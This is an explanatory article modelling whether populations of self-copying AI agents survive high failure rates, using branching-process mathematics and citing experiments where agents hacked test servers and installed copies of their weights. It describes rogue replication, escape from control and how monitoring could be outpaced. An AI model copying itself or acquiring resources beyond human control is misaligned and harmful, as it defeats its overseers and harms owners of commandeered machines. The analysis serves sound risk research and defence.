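# Could a population of self-copying AI agents survive if most of its members fail?

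## Self-copying AI agents and what counts as the death of one

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task over many steps, running commands, moving files, logging in to other computers and checking the results. Because the agent is itself software, it can install and start another agent like itself. Rogue replication is when AI agents copy themselves and acquire resources outside any human's control.

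That definition excludes some similar cases. A self-copying agent released by a criminal who keeps command of it is an unusual kind of malware, and it becomes rogue only when the criminal can no longer direct or stop it. Laboratory tests are also excluded. After Anthropic published experiments on self-copying agents in October 2026, Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents and explicitly told them to spread (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Such experiments test whether agents can copy themselves, not whether they would do so unprompted.

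Agents are also unreliable. One that slipped out of control today might well fail within days because the rent on its server lapsed or it deleted a file it needed. But bacteria and computer viruses persist even though most individuals are short-lived, so the failure of a typical agent doesn't show that a population of them would be harmless. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, draws on both comparisons: an antibiotic can clear the susceptible part of an infection and leave resistant strains that seed the next one, and in models of computer viruses, containment depends on how fast responders act relative to new infections.

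A population of self-copying agents can survive the failure of all its original members if enough of them copy themselves first. In a hypothetical population of 100 agents, 70 might fail before making any copies. If the other 30 each start four working copies before failing too, 120 agents will be running after all the original 100 have failed.

### Instances, copies and two kinds of failure

An instance is one running AI agent, with its model, tools and resources, that can try to start further agents. A viable copy is a new instance that can make further copies. A fatal failure is an event that permanently ends an instance, such as lost hosting, exhausted funds, a shutdown or a self-inflicted crash. After a recoverable failure, the instance still runs and can try again. "Death" here means fatal failure, whether or not the agent was ever alive.

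An agent that "fails nine times out of ten" to copy itself may survive its failed attempts or be destroyed by them. If it keeps running after each failure, it uses up some time and money but eventually makes a copy. If each failure also wipes the agent's own server, the agent will usually be gone after the first attempt. The success rate per attempt is the same in both cases, but the agent is far more likely to copy itself in the first.

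*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) presents a mathematical model of AI populations that separates failed attempts to add members from the loss of existing ones. One parameter is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and another is the fraction of existing members that the population loses in the time one attempt takes. A failed attempt neither adds nor removes members. The population loses members when agents use up their computing budgets, lose access to resources, or are noticed by someone who shuts them down.

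Experiments rarely need to separate recoverable failures from fatal ones, so their results take some care to interpret. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had models break into deliberately vulnerable test servers and install working copies there. When a run stalled at the copying stage, the usual cause was a file transfer that timed out or an overflow of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can work from at one time. A timed-out transfer is plainly recoverable, but an overflow is harder to classify because it may end the agent's session, which is fatal unless something on the machine restarts it.

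### Two kinds of replicator

What can kill an instance depends largely on what it has to copy.

One kind of replicator copies its own model to each new machine. It must copy the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, along with the software that runs them and the program, often called a harness, through which the model uses tools. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication in this sense, as deploying "a complete, functional replica", with weights, application code and runtime environment, without human supervision. The largest model that copied itself in the tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has about 119 gigabytes of weights and ran on two H100s, expensive processors found mostly in data centers. Two smaller models in the same tests each ran on a single processor of the previous generation.

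Once the transfer is complete, such a copy doesn't depend on an outside service for its model, so no company can cut it off by closing an account. It dies when it loses its hardware, which can happen because the machine's owner notices and wipes it, a rental payment bounces, or a routine process reclaims the capacity. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* simulates the last of these with an automated process that periodically scales down running services. Replacement hardware is also hard to find, since only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable processors, as Air and colleagues point out. The largest models have to run in data centers, where, as Nolan notes, their developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down.

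Small models that anyone can download loosen that constraint. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), the Anthropic study Kurtzer objected to, considers replicators on smart ovens and off-brand television boxes, with no central point at which to shut them off. The researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model, slowly, by splitting it across 15 Android TV boxes, none of which had enough memory to hold it alone. An instance split this way can presumably die in a new way, because if someone unplugs one box, the model lacks a piece until the agent finds another box to put it on.

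The other kind of replicator copies very little data. The standard example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became popular in early 2026. OpenClaw agents differ from one another in a handful of text files that hold each agent's instructions and character. These files total about 50 kilobytes, which is more than two million times smaller than the 119 gigabytes of weights above. The framework is free to download, and the agent does its thinking with a company-hosted model that it reaches over the internet. To copy itself, the agent obtains a server, installs the framework, sends over its files and starts the new agent.

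An agent that does not carry its own model weights depends on outside companies. A hosting company can close its server, as it can with an agent that does carry its weights. The company that hosts the model can also recognise the agent's requests and refuse them, and an agent that must pay for every request needs a steady source of money. The agent can recover from some of these setbacks because its framework lets it switch to another provider or to an openly available model, provided that the substitute is good enough to keep a long-running agent going. According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *personality self replicators*, such an agent can adapt by rewriting its own prompt at will but probably cannot do any useful retraining, because the frontier model it relies on belongs to someone else.

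Some agents rely on outside services for only part of the process. In a minority of successful runs, the agents that Air and colleagues tested downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository, instead of copying them from the machine they were on. A copy made that way needs a public website when it is created, but only its own hardware afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers could reach only through Anthropic's servers, had no access to its own weights, so it installed Qwen's instead. The parent depended on a hosted model, while the offspring had its own weights. The offspring was a "copy" only in a loose sense, because it was a different model with different abilities, and whether it could have repeated what its parent did depends on Qwen's abilities rather than Claude's.

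### What to count as one member

To tell whether a population is growing, we have to decide what to count. Crawley and Tanaka define an AI population as a set of active AI systems and a unit as one member of it, with a specified configuration of model, tools, resource budget and record-keeping. A system joins the population when it begins to take part and can contribute to later attempts to add units. They count systems rather than machines, processes or calls to a hosted model, so the 15 television boxes make one unit.

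Weights that arrive on a new machine but never run clearly don't add to the population, because copying weights matters only if it results in another active system. This is common. Qwen3.6-27B got its weights onto the target in 27 of the runs by Air and colleagues, but 11 of those runs produced no working model. Counting suspicious file transfers would therefore overestimate the number of births.

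Many agents start subagents to handle parts of a job. Crawley and Tanaka count a controlling agent and its internal subagents as one unit "when they act as one system". This seems right for the usual arrangement, because otherwise a controller that started fifty subagents and stopped them an hour later would add fifty births and fifty deaths to the count with no real change in the population. Deciding whether they act as one system takes judgement, and a practical test might be what would happen if the controller crashed. A subagent would count as a separate unit if it kept running and could still make copies, and as part of the controller's unit if it stopped.

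The definition is hardest to apply to an instance that is paused and later restarted. Only active systems belong to the population, so a paused instance has left it. Restarting a system counts as growth only if it yields an additional active system, and the definition does not specify whether "additional" is relative to the moment before the restart or the time before the pause. Either reading gives a sound count if applied consistently. It would be a mistake to record the pause as a death without recording the restart as a birth, or the reverse.

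If a fatal failure is defined as one that ends an instance permanently, a pause is a recoverable failure and the paused instance counts as dormant. Under this definition, nobody can be certain that a stopped instance is dead while there is a saved version that something might restart. A saved version can also start more than once. Air and colleagues stored snapshots of machines on which copying had succeeded and launched later runs from them. Restarting one snapshot on two machines would restore the old instance and create a new one.

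A copy may also run perfectly well but be unable to copy itself. Crawley and Tanaka require a unit to be "capable of helping add further units", which is a weaker requirement than being able to add them itself. An agent that could never install another agent, but that earns money for the ones that can, is a unit under their definition but not a viable copy. Their looser wording makes sense for a population whose members work together, because helpers raise the other members' chances. It is too loose for tracing descent. An instance might start ten competent copies, but if none of them can make another, the line ends with them.

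The same gap appears in the experimental literature. Air and colleagues count a replication as successful once the new model answers requests, and treat its ability to make another copy as a separate, stricter criterion. Their main success rates therefore measure working replicas, which may not be viable copies. Crawley and Tanaka also let a population grow by recruiting AI systems that were already running, so it can gain members that no existing member made.

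### Surviving instances, surviving lineages and harm

Arguments about rogue replication often confuse claims that need separate evidence. An instance's survival depends on its own hosting, funds and mistakes, and a present-day agent probably would not survive for long. A lineage consists of a founder, which is an instance that no other member of the population made, and all its descendants. The lineage survives as long as any one of its members does, so the founder's early failure is little evidence that the lineage will fail.

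A population of AI agents can persist even if every lineage in it eventually dies out. Cadotte gives the example of a coding agent with permission to copy itself for large jobs. A small fraction of the copies start further copies outside the authorised environment, and monitoring removes these fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average. In the model, every unauthorised lineage eventually dies out. But if the authorised population keeps expanding, it can start new unauthorised lineages faster than monitoring removes the old ones. The expected number of unauthorised copies then grows without limit, even though monitoring would appear to work to anyone who followed a single lineage.

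Cadotte separates reproductive success from human interests because agents that reproduce entirely within the rules can still damage people's interests through what they do. Agents that replicate outside the rules can also do little harm. The forum post *what if agent 4 breaks out*, which compares fictional scenarios of AIs replicating freely in the cloud, describes a period when rogue replication has begun but the AIs are not yet capable enough to matter much. Such a population could last for years on scams, spam and other people's computers and remain a nuisance. A single highly capable instance might do serious damage in three days without making a copy.

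If self-copying agents make, on average, more than one viable copy each before failing fatally, their numbers will tend to grow even though most of them fail early. A high failure rate among individual agents therefore does not prove that the population will die out.

The argument depends on several assumptions that may not hold. It assumes that copies are about as good at copying as their parents were, generation after generation. Errors could build up or, just as possibly, later copies could benefit from notes that earlier ones left. It also assumes that a growing population does not run short of machines, money or credentials. Crawley and Tanaka state that assumption openly, along with another, that an agent's risk of loss stays the same however many agents there are, and they concede that larger populations may face a higher risk of detection. In its simplest form, the argument has agents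 working alone, although cooperation could help a large group and do nothing for a small one. It uses averages, but a lineage with only one or two members can end through bad luck. Finally, it treats deaths as independent. This looks especially doubtful for agents that copy only their instruction files, because thousands of them might depend on the same hosted model, and the company that runs it could stop them all on the same day with one decision.

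## When a population of unreliable copies can survive

The simplest model of a self-copying population counts generations rather than clock time. A founder is generation 0, its viable copies are generation 1, their viable copies are generation 2, and so on. Each instance leaves some number of viable copies, possibly none, and then dies. The average number of viable copies per instance is the reproduction number, R. In the earlier example of 100 agents, 70 left no copies and 30 left four each, so R was 1.2.

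Mathematicians call this model a Galton-Watson process. It depends only on the offspring distribution, which gives the probability p₀ that an instance leaves no viable copies, p₁ that it leaves exactly one, p₂ that it leaves exactly two, and so on. R is the mean of this distribution, p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …. In *An introduction to Galton-Watson trees and their local limits*, Abraham and Delmas (2015) define the process as one in which all individuals have the same offspring distribution and the number that one leaves is independent of the number that any other leaves. The process is subcritical if R is below one, critical if R equals one and supercritical if R is above one.

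The model does not treat recoverable failures separately. They affect R only if they use up time or money that would have gone into making more copies.

### The surname problem

The process is named after Francis Galton and Henry William Watson, two Victorians who studied why surnames die out. Prominent families seemed to be disappearing, and some writers inferred that comfort and intellect reduce fertility. The botanist Alphonse de Candolle objected that chance alone must extinguish many families. Galton agreed that nobody could call the losses abnormal without knowing how many to expect from chance. He tried to calculate the answer by hand for 10,000 imaginary people, gave up when the arithmetic became "intolerably tedious", and put the question to the readers of the *Educational Times*. Watson, a clergyman and mathematician, responded. In their 1874 paper, *On the Probability of the Extinction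 of Families*, they concluded that every surname tends to extinction, even when the male population grows without limit.

They were wrong, and Bienaymé had published the right answer almost thirty years earlier. His 1845 paper, *De la loi de multiplication et de la durée des familles*, stated without proof that families are certain to die out if men leave one son or fewer on average, but that above one the probability of extinction approaches a limit below 100%. According to *Re-inventing Willis*, a history by Simkin and Roychowdhury, Antoine Augustin Cournot solved a special case in 1847, posed as a question about a gambler going bankrupt, and the Danish mathematician Johan Frederik Steffensen published the correct theorem for surnames in 1930.

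Researchers later used the same mathematics to study mutant genes and nuclear chain reactions. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, and Cadotte (2026) both applied it to AI agents that start other agents.

### Why the threshold is one

Watson's method was sound, and his mistake came at the last step. He packed the offspring distribution into a single function, the generating function:

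f(s) = p₀ + p₁s + p₂s² + p₃s³ + …

Suppose each copy's line of descent has died out with probability s, independently of the others. Then f(s) is the probability that all the founder's descendants have died out. The founder made no copies with probability p₀. With probability p₁ it made one, whose line has died out with probability s. With probability p₂ it made two, whose lines have both died out with probability s², and so on.

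Now let qₙ be the chance that a founder's lineage has died out by generation n. The founder exists, so q₀ = 0. For the lineage to be gone by generation n + 1, the line of every copy that the founder made must end within n generations of its own start. Therefore qₙ₊₁ = f(qₙ). *Branching Processes* (2007) carries the derivation on from there. The sequence begins 0, p₀, f(p₀), and it can never fall, because a lineage that has died out by one generation has also died out by the next. Nor can it exceed 1. It must therefore approach some limit q, which is the extinction probability, and applying f to that limit leaves it unchanged:

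q = f(q)

The equation always has the solution q = 1, since the probabilities in the offspring distribution add up to 1. If there is a smaller solution, that is the extinction probability. If r is any solution between 0 and 1, the sequence starts at 0, which is at most r. Because f never decreases as s increases, and f(r) = r, applying f to a number that is at most r gives a result that is also at most r. So no term of the sequence exceeds r. Since the sequence increases towards a solution and can't exceed any other, it converges to the smallest one.

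Whether a solution below 1 exists depends on R. Solutions are the points where the curve f(s) meets the diagonal line of height s, for s between 0 and 1. The curve starts at height p₀, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the diagonal at s = 1. It bends upwards if any instance can leave two or more copies. Its slope at s = 1 is p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …, which is R. When R is above one, the curve is steeper than the diagonal at s = 1, so it lies below the diagonal just before that point. Since it started on or above the diagonal, it must have met it earlier, at height q. When R is one or less, a curve that bends upwards stays above the diagonal until s = 1, so the only solution is 1 and extinction is certain.

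Abraham and Delmas also cover the cases where the curve is a straight line because no instance leaves more than one copy. If some instances leave none, the lineage is a single chain that eventually ends. If every instance leaves exactly one, the curve is the diagonal itself, and the chain never ends even though R equals one. This is the only exception to the rule that extinction is certain when R is at most one, and it doesn't matter in practice because no real agent is reliable enough to copy itself without ever failing.

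Cadotte uses a quicker argument for R below one. The expected number of members in generation n is Rⁿ, and the chance that a lineage still has any members in that generation cannot exceed this number. At R = 0.9, fewer than one lineage in a hundred reaches generation 44.

In the critical case, the average size of a lineage stays at one forever, but almost every lineage disappears. Bienaymé imagined men with an equal chance of having two sons or none. He calculated that about five of 100 families would remain after 11 or 12 centuries, at three generations a century. Those five must have about 20 men each for the average to stay at one. In Watson and Galton's critical example, where men had no son, one son or two with equal probability, about two-thirds of a million surnames vanished within five generations while the number of men stayed the same.

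Watson and Galton's supercritical example, in which men have 1.25 sons on average, shows the mistake. They found that 237 surnames in a thousand disappear in the first generation and 533 by the tenth, with only six disappearing in the tenth itself. Solving q = f(q) for their numbers gives an eventual total of about 553, but Watson found the solution q = 1 and did not look for another. The argument was that every surname must eventually disappear, because a lost surname never returns and each generation brings an additional chance of loss. Both reasons are true, but surnames that last gain more bearers, so the additional chance soon becomes tiny, and an endless series of shrinking chances need not add up to certainty.

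### Two populations with the same R

Two imaginary populations give a sense of how much individual failure a population can survive. Their numbers, like all the worked figures from here on, are illustrative and are not estimates of what any real agent can do.

In case A, 90% of instances die without leaving a viable copy and the other 10% leave 15 each. In case B, 25% die without leaving one and the other 75% leave two each. R is 1.5 in both cases (0.1 × 15 in A and 0.75 × 2 in B).

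For B the equation is q = 0.25 + 0.75q², which has the solutions 1 and 1/3. The smaller solution is the probability that a founder's lineage dies out, so the lineage survives with probability two-thirds. The equation for Cournot's gambler has the same form, and whenever no member leaves more than two copies, the solution other than 1 is p₀/p₂. For A the equation is q = 0.9 + 0.1q¹⁵, which is easiest to solve by starting with q = 0 and repeatedly substituting the result back into the right-hand side. This gives 0.900, 0.921, 0.929, 0.933 and so on, approaching about 0.939, so a founder's lineage survives with a probability of only about 6%.

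| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Instances that leave no viable copy | 90% | 25% |
| Viable copies left by each of the others | 15 | 2 |
| R | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Variance of the number of copies | 20.25 | 0.75 |
| Chance of survival from 1 founder | 6.1% | 66.7% |
| Chance of survival from 10 independent founders | 47% | over 99.9% |
| Chance of survival from 50 independent founders | 96% | over 99.9% |

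A population can therefore stay above the threshold even if 90% of its instances fail. The same is true of any failure rate below 100%, provided the successful instances make enough copies. If 99% of instances left no copies, R would still be above one if the rest left more than 100 each. But frequent failure limits the chance that any one lineage gets established. A lineage ends if its founder leaves no copies, so in case A the chance of survival could never be above 10%, however many copies the successful founders made.

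Most of the danger in case A comes at the start. If the founder makes its 15 copies, its lineage's chance of survival rises from 6% to 61%. In case B, the corresponding rise is from 67% to 89%.

If each lineage dies out independently with probability q, then N lineages all die out with probability q to the power N, as Sawaya and Klaere (2012) explain in *Extinction in a branching process*. For 50 founders in case A, that probability is about 4%, so there is a 96% chance that at least one lineage survives. The same is true of a single lineage that has grown to 50 living members, because in this model each member has the same chance of leaving a surviving lineage as a new founder. For its chance of survival to reach 99%, a lineage needs 73 living members in case A and five in case B.

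Estimates of R based on a few escapes can therefore be misleading. Suppose ten case A founders escape, one at a time, and someone tracks each lineage. There is a 53% chance that all ten lineages die out. That would look like good evidence that such agents cannot sustain themselves, even though R is 1.5 and the next founder is as likely as any of the first ten to start a population that keeps growing.

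A forecast based on R also underestimates the size of the lineages that survive, especially in case A. After ten generations, the expected size of a lineage is about 58 in both cases (1.5 to the tenth power). Hardly any lineage in case A is near that size, because about 94% have died out and the other 6% average roughly 940 members. In case B, the surviving lineages average about 86.

Human families show a milder version of the same pattern. *Some Notes on the History of Branching Processes, from my Perspective* (Jagers, 2009) gives an average of two sons and an extinction probability of 0.75 as realistic values for men in historic times. With these values, three-quarters of male lines would end while the number of men doubled every generation.

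### Variance and the chance of getting established

What separates A from B is the spread of the offspring distribution, and the usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. When R is only slightly above one, a simple rule connects it to survival. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane derived the rule in the 1920s for a new beneficial gene, which can vanish by bad luck while only a few individuals carry it. Boenkost and Kersting (2021), in *Haldane's asymptotics for supercritical branching processes in an iid random environment*, state it as

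chance of survival ≈ 2(R − 1) / variance

Close to the threshold, then, doubling the variance halves a founder's chances, and doubling the margin by which R exceeds one doubles them.

At R = 1.5, Haldane's rule is already unreliable. It gives 4.9% for case A, close to the true 6.1%, but an impossible 133% for case B. The problem is that the rule drops a term. Near the top right corner of the diagram, the curve f is approximately a parabola with the same slope and bend. Finding where this parabola meets the diagonal gives 2(R − 1) / [variance + R(R − 1)]. Haldane's rule omits R(R − 1) because it is negligible when R is close to one. Restoring it gives 4.8% for A and 67% for B. The result for B is exact because f is itself a parabola when no instance leaves more than two copies.

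The mean and variance together still don't determine the probability of extinction. Sawaya and Klaere compare two distributions of offspring that both have a mean of two and a maximum of 20. One is binomial, the distribution of successes in 20 independent attempts that each succeed a tenth of the time, and it gives an extinction probability of 18%. The other is a truncated geometric distribution, in which many individuals leave no offspring and a few leave a great many, and it gives 50%. The paper also finds that the worst case for a given mean and maximum is for every individual to leave either none or the maximum. With the same mean of two and maximum of 20, a population with this "long shot" distribution dies out 92% of the time. Knowing the variance as well lowers the worst case to 33% for a distribution with the binomial's variance, and to 64% for one with the geometric's.

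Cases A and B are both long shots in this sense, with maximums of 15 and two, so their survival figures are guaranteed minimums. If R is 1.5 and no instance can leave more than two viable copies, a founder's lineage has at least a 67% chance of surviving. The guarantee falls to 6% if an instance might leave as many as 15, and to 0.6% if it might leave 150. We can therefore predict very little about one escaped agent from an estimate of R alone, without some limit on how many copies an instance can make.

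It is unclear which case a real agent would resemble. An agent that installs a copy or two before its rent runs out would be close to B. One that usually makes no copies but occasionally finds a large group of machines it can use would be closer to A.

### When some of the copies do not work

R counts only viable copies. Suppose each working instance makes 1.3 copies on average before it dies, but only 70% of those copies can run and make further copies. R is then 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, and every lineage eventually dies out. An average founder's lineage would still produce about 14 new copies first, including those that don't work, so an observer counting copies would see a good deal of activity. The viable share would have to rise to 77% for R to reach one.

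Probabilists call this thinning. If each copy is viable with probability v, independently of the rest, the new generating function is f(1 − v + vs), and its slope at the corner is v times the old one. When there are several stages of thinning, their probabilities multiply. If a copy must pass four steps (for example, arriving intact, starting up, getting access to its tools and reaching another machine) and passes each with probability 0.9, 66% of copies get through. An instance that attempted an average of 1.5 copies would then have an R of 0.98.

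In experiments by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working model in 59% of the runs in which its weights reached the target. At that rate, an instance would have to complete about 1.7 transfers on average just to reach R = 1, even if every working model could make further copies.

Thinning reduces a lineage's chance of survival proportionally more than it reduces R. If 30% of copies fail in cases A and B, R falls by 30% in both, from 1.5 to 1.05. A founder's chance of survival falls from 67% to 14% in case B and from 6% to 1% in case A. Haldane's rule works well this close to the threshold, giving 15% and 1%. Measures that make copying less reliable could therefore prevent most lineages from becoming established even if they failed to push R below one. These measures are less effective when there are many founders. With 50 founders, the population in case A still survives about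 40% of the time after thinning.

### Lineages that die out and are replaced

Below the threshold, every lineage eventually dies out, but it may produce many instances first. A founder makes R copies on average, those copies make an average of R² in total, and so on. When R is below one, the sum 1 + R + R² + … equals 1/(1 − R), so at R = 0.9 a lineage totals ten instances on average, including the founder.

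Suppose 20 new founders appear in every generation. They might be copies that escape from an authorised population, as in Cadotte's example, or that criminals have lost control of. In the long run, the population averages 20 new founders, 18 copies of the previous generation's founders, 16.2 copies of copies of the founders before those, and so on, for a total of 200. It stays around 200 as long as new founders keep appearing at that rate, even though every lineage in it dies out.

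Anyone who counted only the total could easily mistake such a population for a self-sustaining one. If the supply stopped, the expected number would shrink by a tenth each generation and fall below one after 51 generations, whereas a supercritical population that was already large would keep growing.

The long-run average population is the number of founders per generation divided by 1 − R. With 20 founders and R = 0.9, it is 200. Either halving the number of founders or lowering R to 0.8 would reduce it to 100. Small changes in R have a larger effect close to the threshold of R = 1. At R = 0.99, the same 20 founders would sustain a population of 2,000.

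### What the model assumes

All of these results depend on four assumptions.

The calculation depends most on the assumption that the agents are independent of each other. This assumption justifies using s² for two copies and multiplying q by itself 50 times for 50 founders. Jagers defends it as a proper idealisation, a way of making precise the idea that populations change through what individuals do, but admits that it "takes us far from reality". If 50 founders share a hosting account that one company can close, the 96% chance of survival calculated for case A is far too high.

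The model also treats all instances as identical. Luck can still make their results vary as widely as in case A, but a successful parent's copies have no better prospects than any others. Suppose instead that the successful 10% in case A succeed because of something in their instructions, and that they pass it on to every copy. The first generation would look the same, but the successful lineages would then multiply fifteenfold each generation and never die out, while the rest would end at once. A founder's lineage would therefore have a 10% chance of surviving instead of 6%. If copies lost abilities, the chance would be lower.

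Watson and Galton assumed that the chances of having sons stayed constant. They acknowledged that these chances must vary over time, but thought the change too slow to upset their general conclusions. Bienaymé took the variation more seriously. He reckoned that recorded history covered about 200 generations. Over that time, a fixed average even slightly above one son per man would have produced far more people than there were, so he inferred that the average must have been sometimes above one and sometimes below it. For software, the relevant conditions could change within weeks as companies patch their systems and better models appear, so an R measured in one month may not hold in the next.

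Finally, the model assumes an unlimited supply of hosts, so a lineage with R above one either dies out or grows forever. At R = 1.5, the expected number of descendants of one founder passes 600 million by generation 50, by which time suitable machines would surely be scarce. The assumption is much safer for the first few generations, when a handful of agents have plenty of machines to choose from. Most of the lineages that die out through bad luck do so in those generations.

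## How fast instances copy and how long they last

The Galton-Watson model counts generations, so it can show that a population will grow but not whether the growth takes a week or a decade. The linear birth-death process adds clock time. Each living instance makes viable copies at a birth rate b and dies at a death rate d, and neither rate depends on the instance's age or the population's size. *On the Generalized "Birth-and-Death" Process* (Kendall, 1948) analyses a broader version in which both rates can change over time.

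With a death rate of d per day, an instance lives 1/d days on average. It makes b copies a day while it lives, so

R = b/d

The expected population grows at the rate b − d, which is positive exactly when R is above one.

Let q be the probability that a founder's lineage goes extinct. The founder dies before copying itself with probability d/(b + d), which ends the lineage. It makes a copy first with probability b/(b + d), which leaves two instances whose lines must both die out. Therefore q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)]q². The solutions are 1 and d/b, and q is the smaller one, which is d/b, or 1/R, when R is above one. At R = 1.5, a founder's lineage survives with probability one-third, which falls between the 6% of case A and the 67% of case B.

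A growing population doubles every 0.693/(b − d) days, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Suppose instances live ten days on average, so the death rate d is 0.1 per day. At R = 2, the birth rate b is 0.2 per day and the population doubles about every 7 days. At R = 1.1, it doubles about every 69 days. Growing from 100 instances to 100,000 takes roughly ten doublings, or about ten weeks in the faster population and almost two years in the slower one.

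R alone does not determine how fast a population grows or shrinks. If instances both copied and died ten times faster, R and the extinction probability would stay the same, but the population would double in a tenth of the time. If R were 2 and instances had a ten-day lifetime, defenders could lower R to 0.5 either by cutting the birth rate to a quarter or by quadrupling the death rate. The population would then halve every 14 days if they cut births, and every three and a half days if they raised deaths.

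### Attempts that fail and attempts that kill

Behind the birth rate is a series of attempts, most of which may fail. Suppose each attempt yields a viable copy with probability a, kills the instance with probability f and otherwise changes nothing. An instance makes 1/f attempts on average before one kills it, and each attempt adds a copies on average, so

R = a/f

An agent that succeeds in 5% of its attempts and dies in 3% has an R of about 1.67. Its lineage dies out with probability f/a = 0.03/0.05 = 60%, so it has a 40% chance of founding a lasting one. The other 92% of attempts are recoverable failures, which affect neither figure. An agent that succeeds in 40% of its attempts and dies in the other 60% succeeds eight times as often, but its R is only 0.67, so every lineage it founds will end. When every failure is fatal, an agent has to succeed more than half the time to keep R above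 1.

Retrying after a recoverable failure helps only if the retries are reasonably quick as well as safe, because an instance can die of something unrelated in the meantime. If another 2% of instances run out of money or lose their hosting in the time one attempt takes, the total risk of death per attempt rises to 5%, and R falls from 1.67 to 1. If attempts took twice as long, that 2% would become 4% and R would be about 0.71.

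The formula also treats each attempt as independent of the others, which isn't always true of real agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the research organisation METR posts its measurements of AI agents, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again doesn't help an agent that failed because the task is beyond its ability.

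Differences between machines can matter a great deal for a small population. Suppose the 5% success rate means that about one instance in 20 lands on a machine where nearly every attempt to copy itself succeeds, while the rest can never copy themselves. If each new copy lands at random, R is still 1.67. But a founder's chance of starting a lasting lineage drops from 40% to about 2%, because 19 founders in 20 can never make a copy.

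### Copying within a half-life

Copying a large model takes time, and if an instance fails partway through, that copy is lost. Suppose an instance makes copies one after another, each taking time T, and has a half-life h. This means it has a 50% chance of surviving any period of length h, however long it has already run. Statisticians call this a constant hazard, because the hazard, which is the rate of failure among instances that have not yet failed, stays the same over time.

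The instance lives long enough to finish one copy with probability p = 2^(−T/h). It finishes a second with probability p², a third with probability p³, and so on. Adding these up gives the expected number of copies:

R = p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p) = 1/(2^(T/h) − 1)

R is above one exactly when p is above one-half, which happens exactly when T is shorter than h. In each period of length T, an instance either dies or becomes two, so the expected population multiplies by 2p. It grows if p is above one-half, with a doubling time of Th/(h − T).

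For an illustrative half-life of seven days, the results are:

| Time to make one copy | R | Chance that a founder's lineage lasts | Expected population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 hours (0.1 of the half-life) | 13.9 | 93% | doubles in 19 hours |
| 3.5 days | 2.4 | 59% | doubles in 7 days |
| 6.3 days | 1.15 | 13% | doubles in 63 days |
| 7 days | 1 | 0 | stays level |
| 14 days | 0.33 | 0 | halves in 14 days |

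For the population to survive, agents must copy themselves a little faster than once per mean lifetime, because each death also wastes the copy in progress. If their half-life is seven days, their mean lifetime is about ten days, but taking eight days per copy is still too slow.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) brought the term "half-life" into the discussion of AI agents. METR had measured each agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. Ord noticed that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. If the failure rate is constant, the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.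 For example, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

If this account is right, the horizon for 80% success should be about 0.32 times the horizon for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. Ord considered that ratio of 0.25 close enough given the noise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, reports 80% horizons between a quarter and a sixth of the same models' 50% horizons, which is somewhat further from the prediction.

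Ord suggested that a long task is a chain of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole, and that agents are therefore poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Agents may already have been getting better at recovering by then. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were markedly better than an early GPT-4 at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating it.

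In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption that an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing per minute if it hasn't failed yet, is constant. Another analyst had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the hazard rate depends on a shape parameter k. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Most agents had a k of about 0.6 and humans about 0.37, which would mean that an agent is less likely to fail per minute once it gets through the first part of a task.

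But the average hazard over all tasks can fall even if the hazard within each task never changes, as Ord had already pointed out in a footnote to the 2025 paper. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, they account for most of the early failures, and the tasks that remain are mostly the safer ones. The same thing would happen with instances. If half of a population has a half-life of one day and the other half has a half-life of ten, the overall death rate starts at 0.38 per day and drops below 0.10 by the fifth day because most of the fragile instances have died, although no instance has become any safer.

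Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's cannot show whether hazards fall, stay constant or rise within each task, because all three can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If the hazard is constant, and long tasks are no riskier per minute than short ones, an agent should succeed twice at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds once at a two-hour task. Zhao found no sign of falling hazards in METR's repeated runs. For most of the strongest models, double successes were more common than a constant hazard would produce, which points to a rising hazard. That result disappeared for the ten strongest models in METR's newer data when Zhao used only tasks that humans had been timed on.

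Even the rising hazard depends on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps on their own. Zhao later tested this assumption and found it false, at least for one artificial task. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of 48 arithmetic steps and the first 24 steps of the same chains. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. So an agent may do worse on long tasks because they are harder from the beginning, rather than because it becomes less reliable as it works or its errors accumulate.

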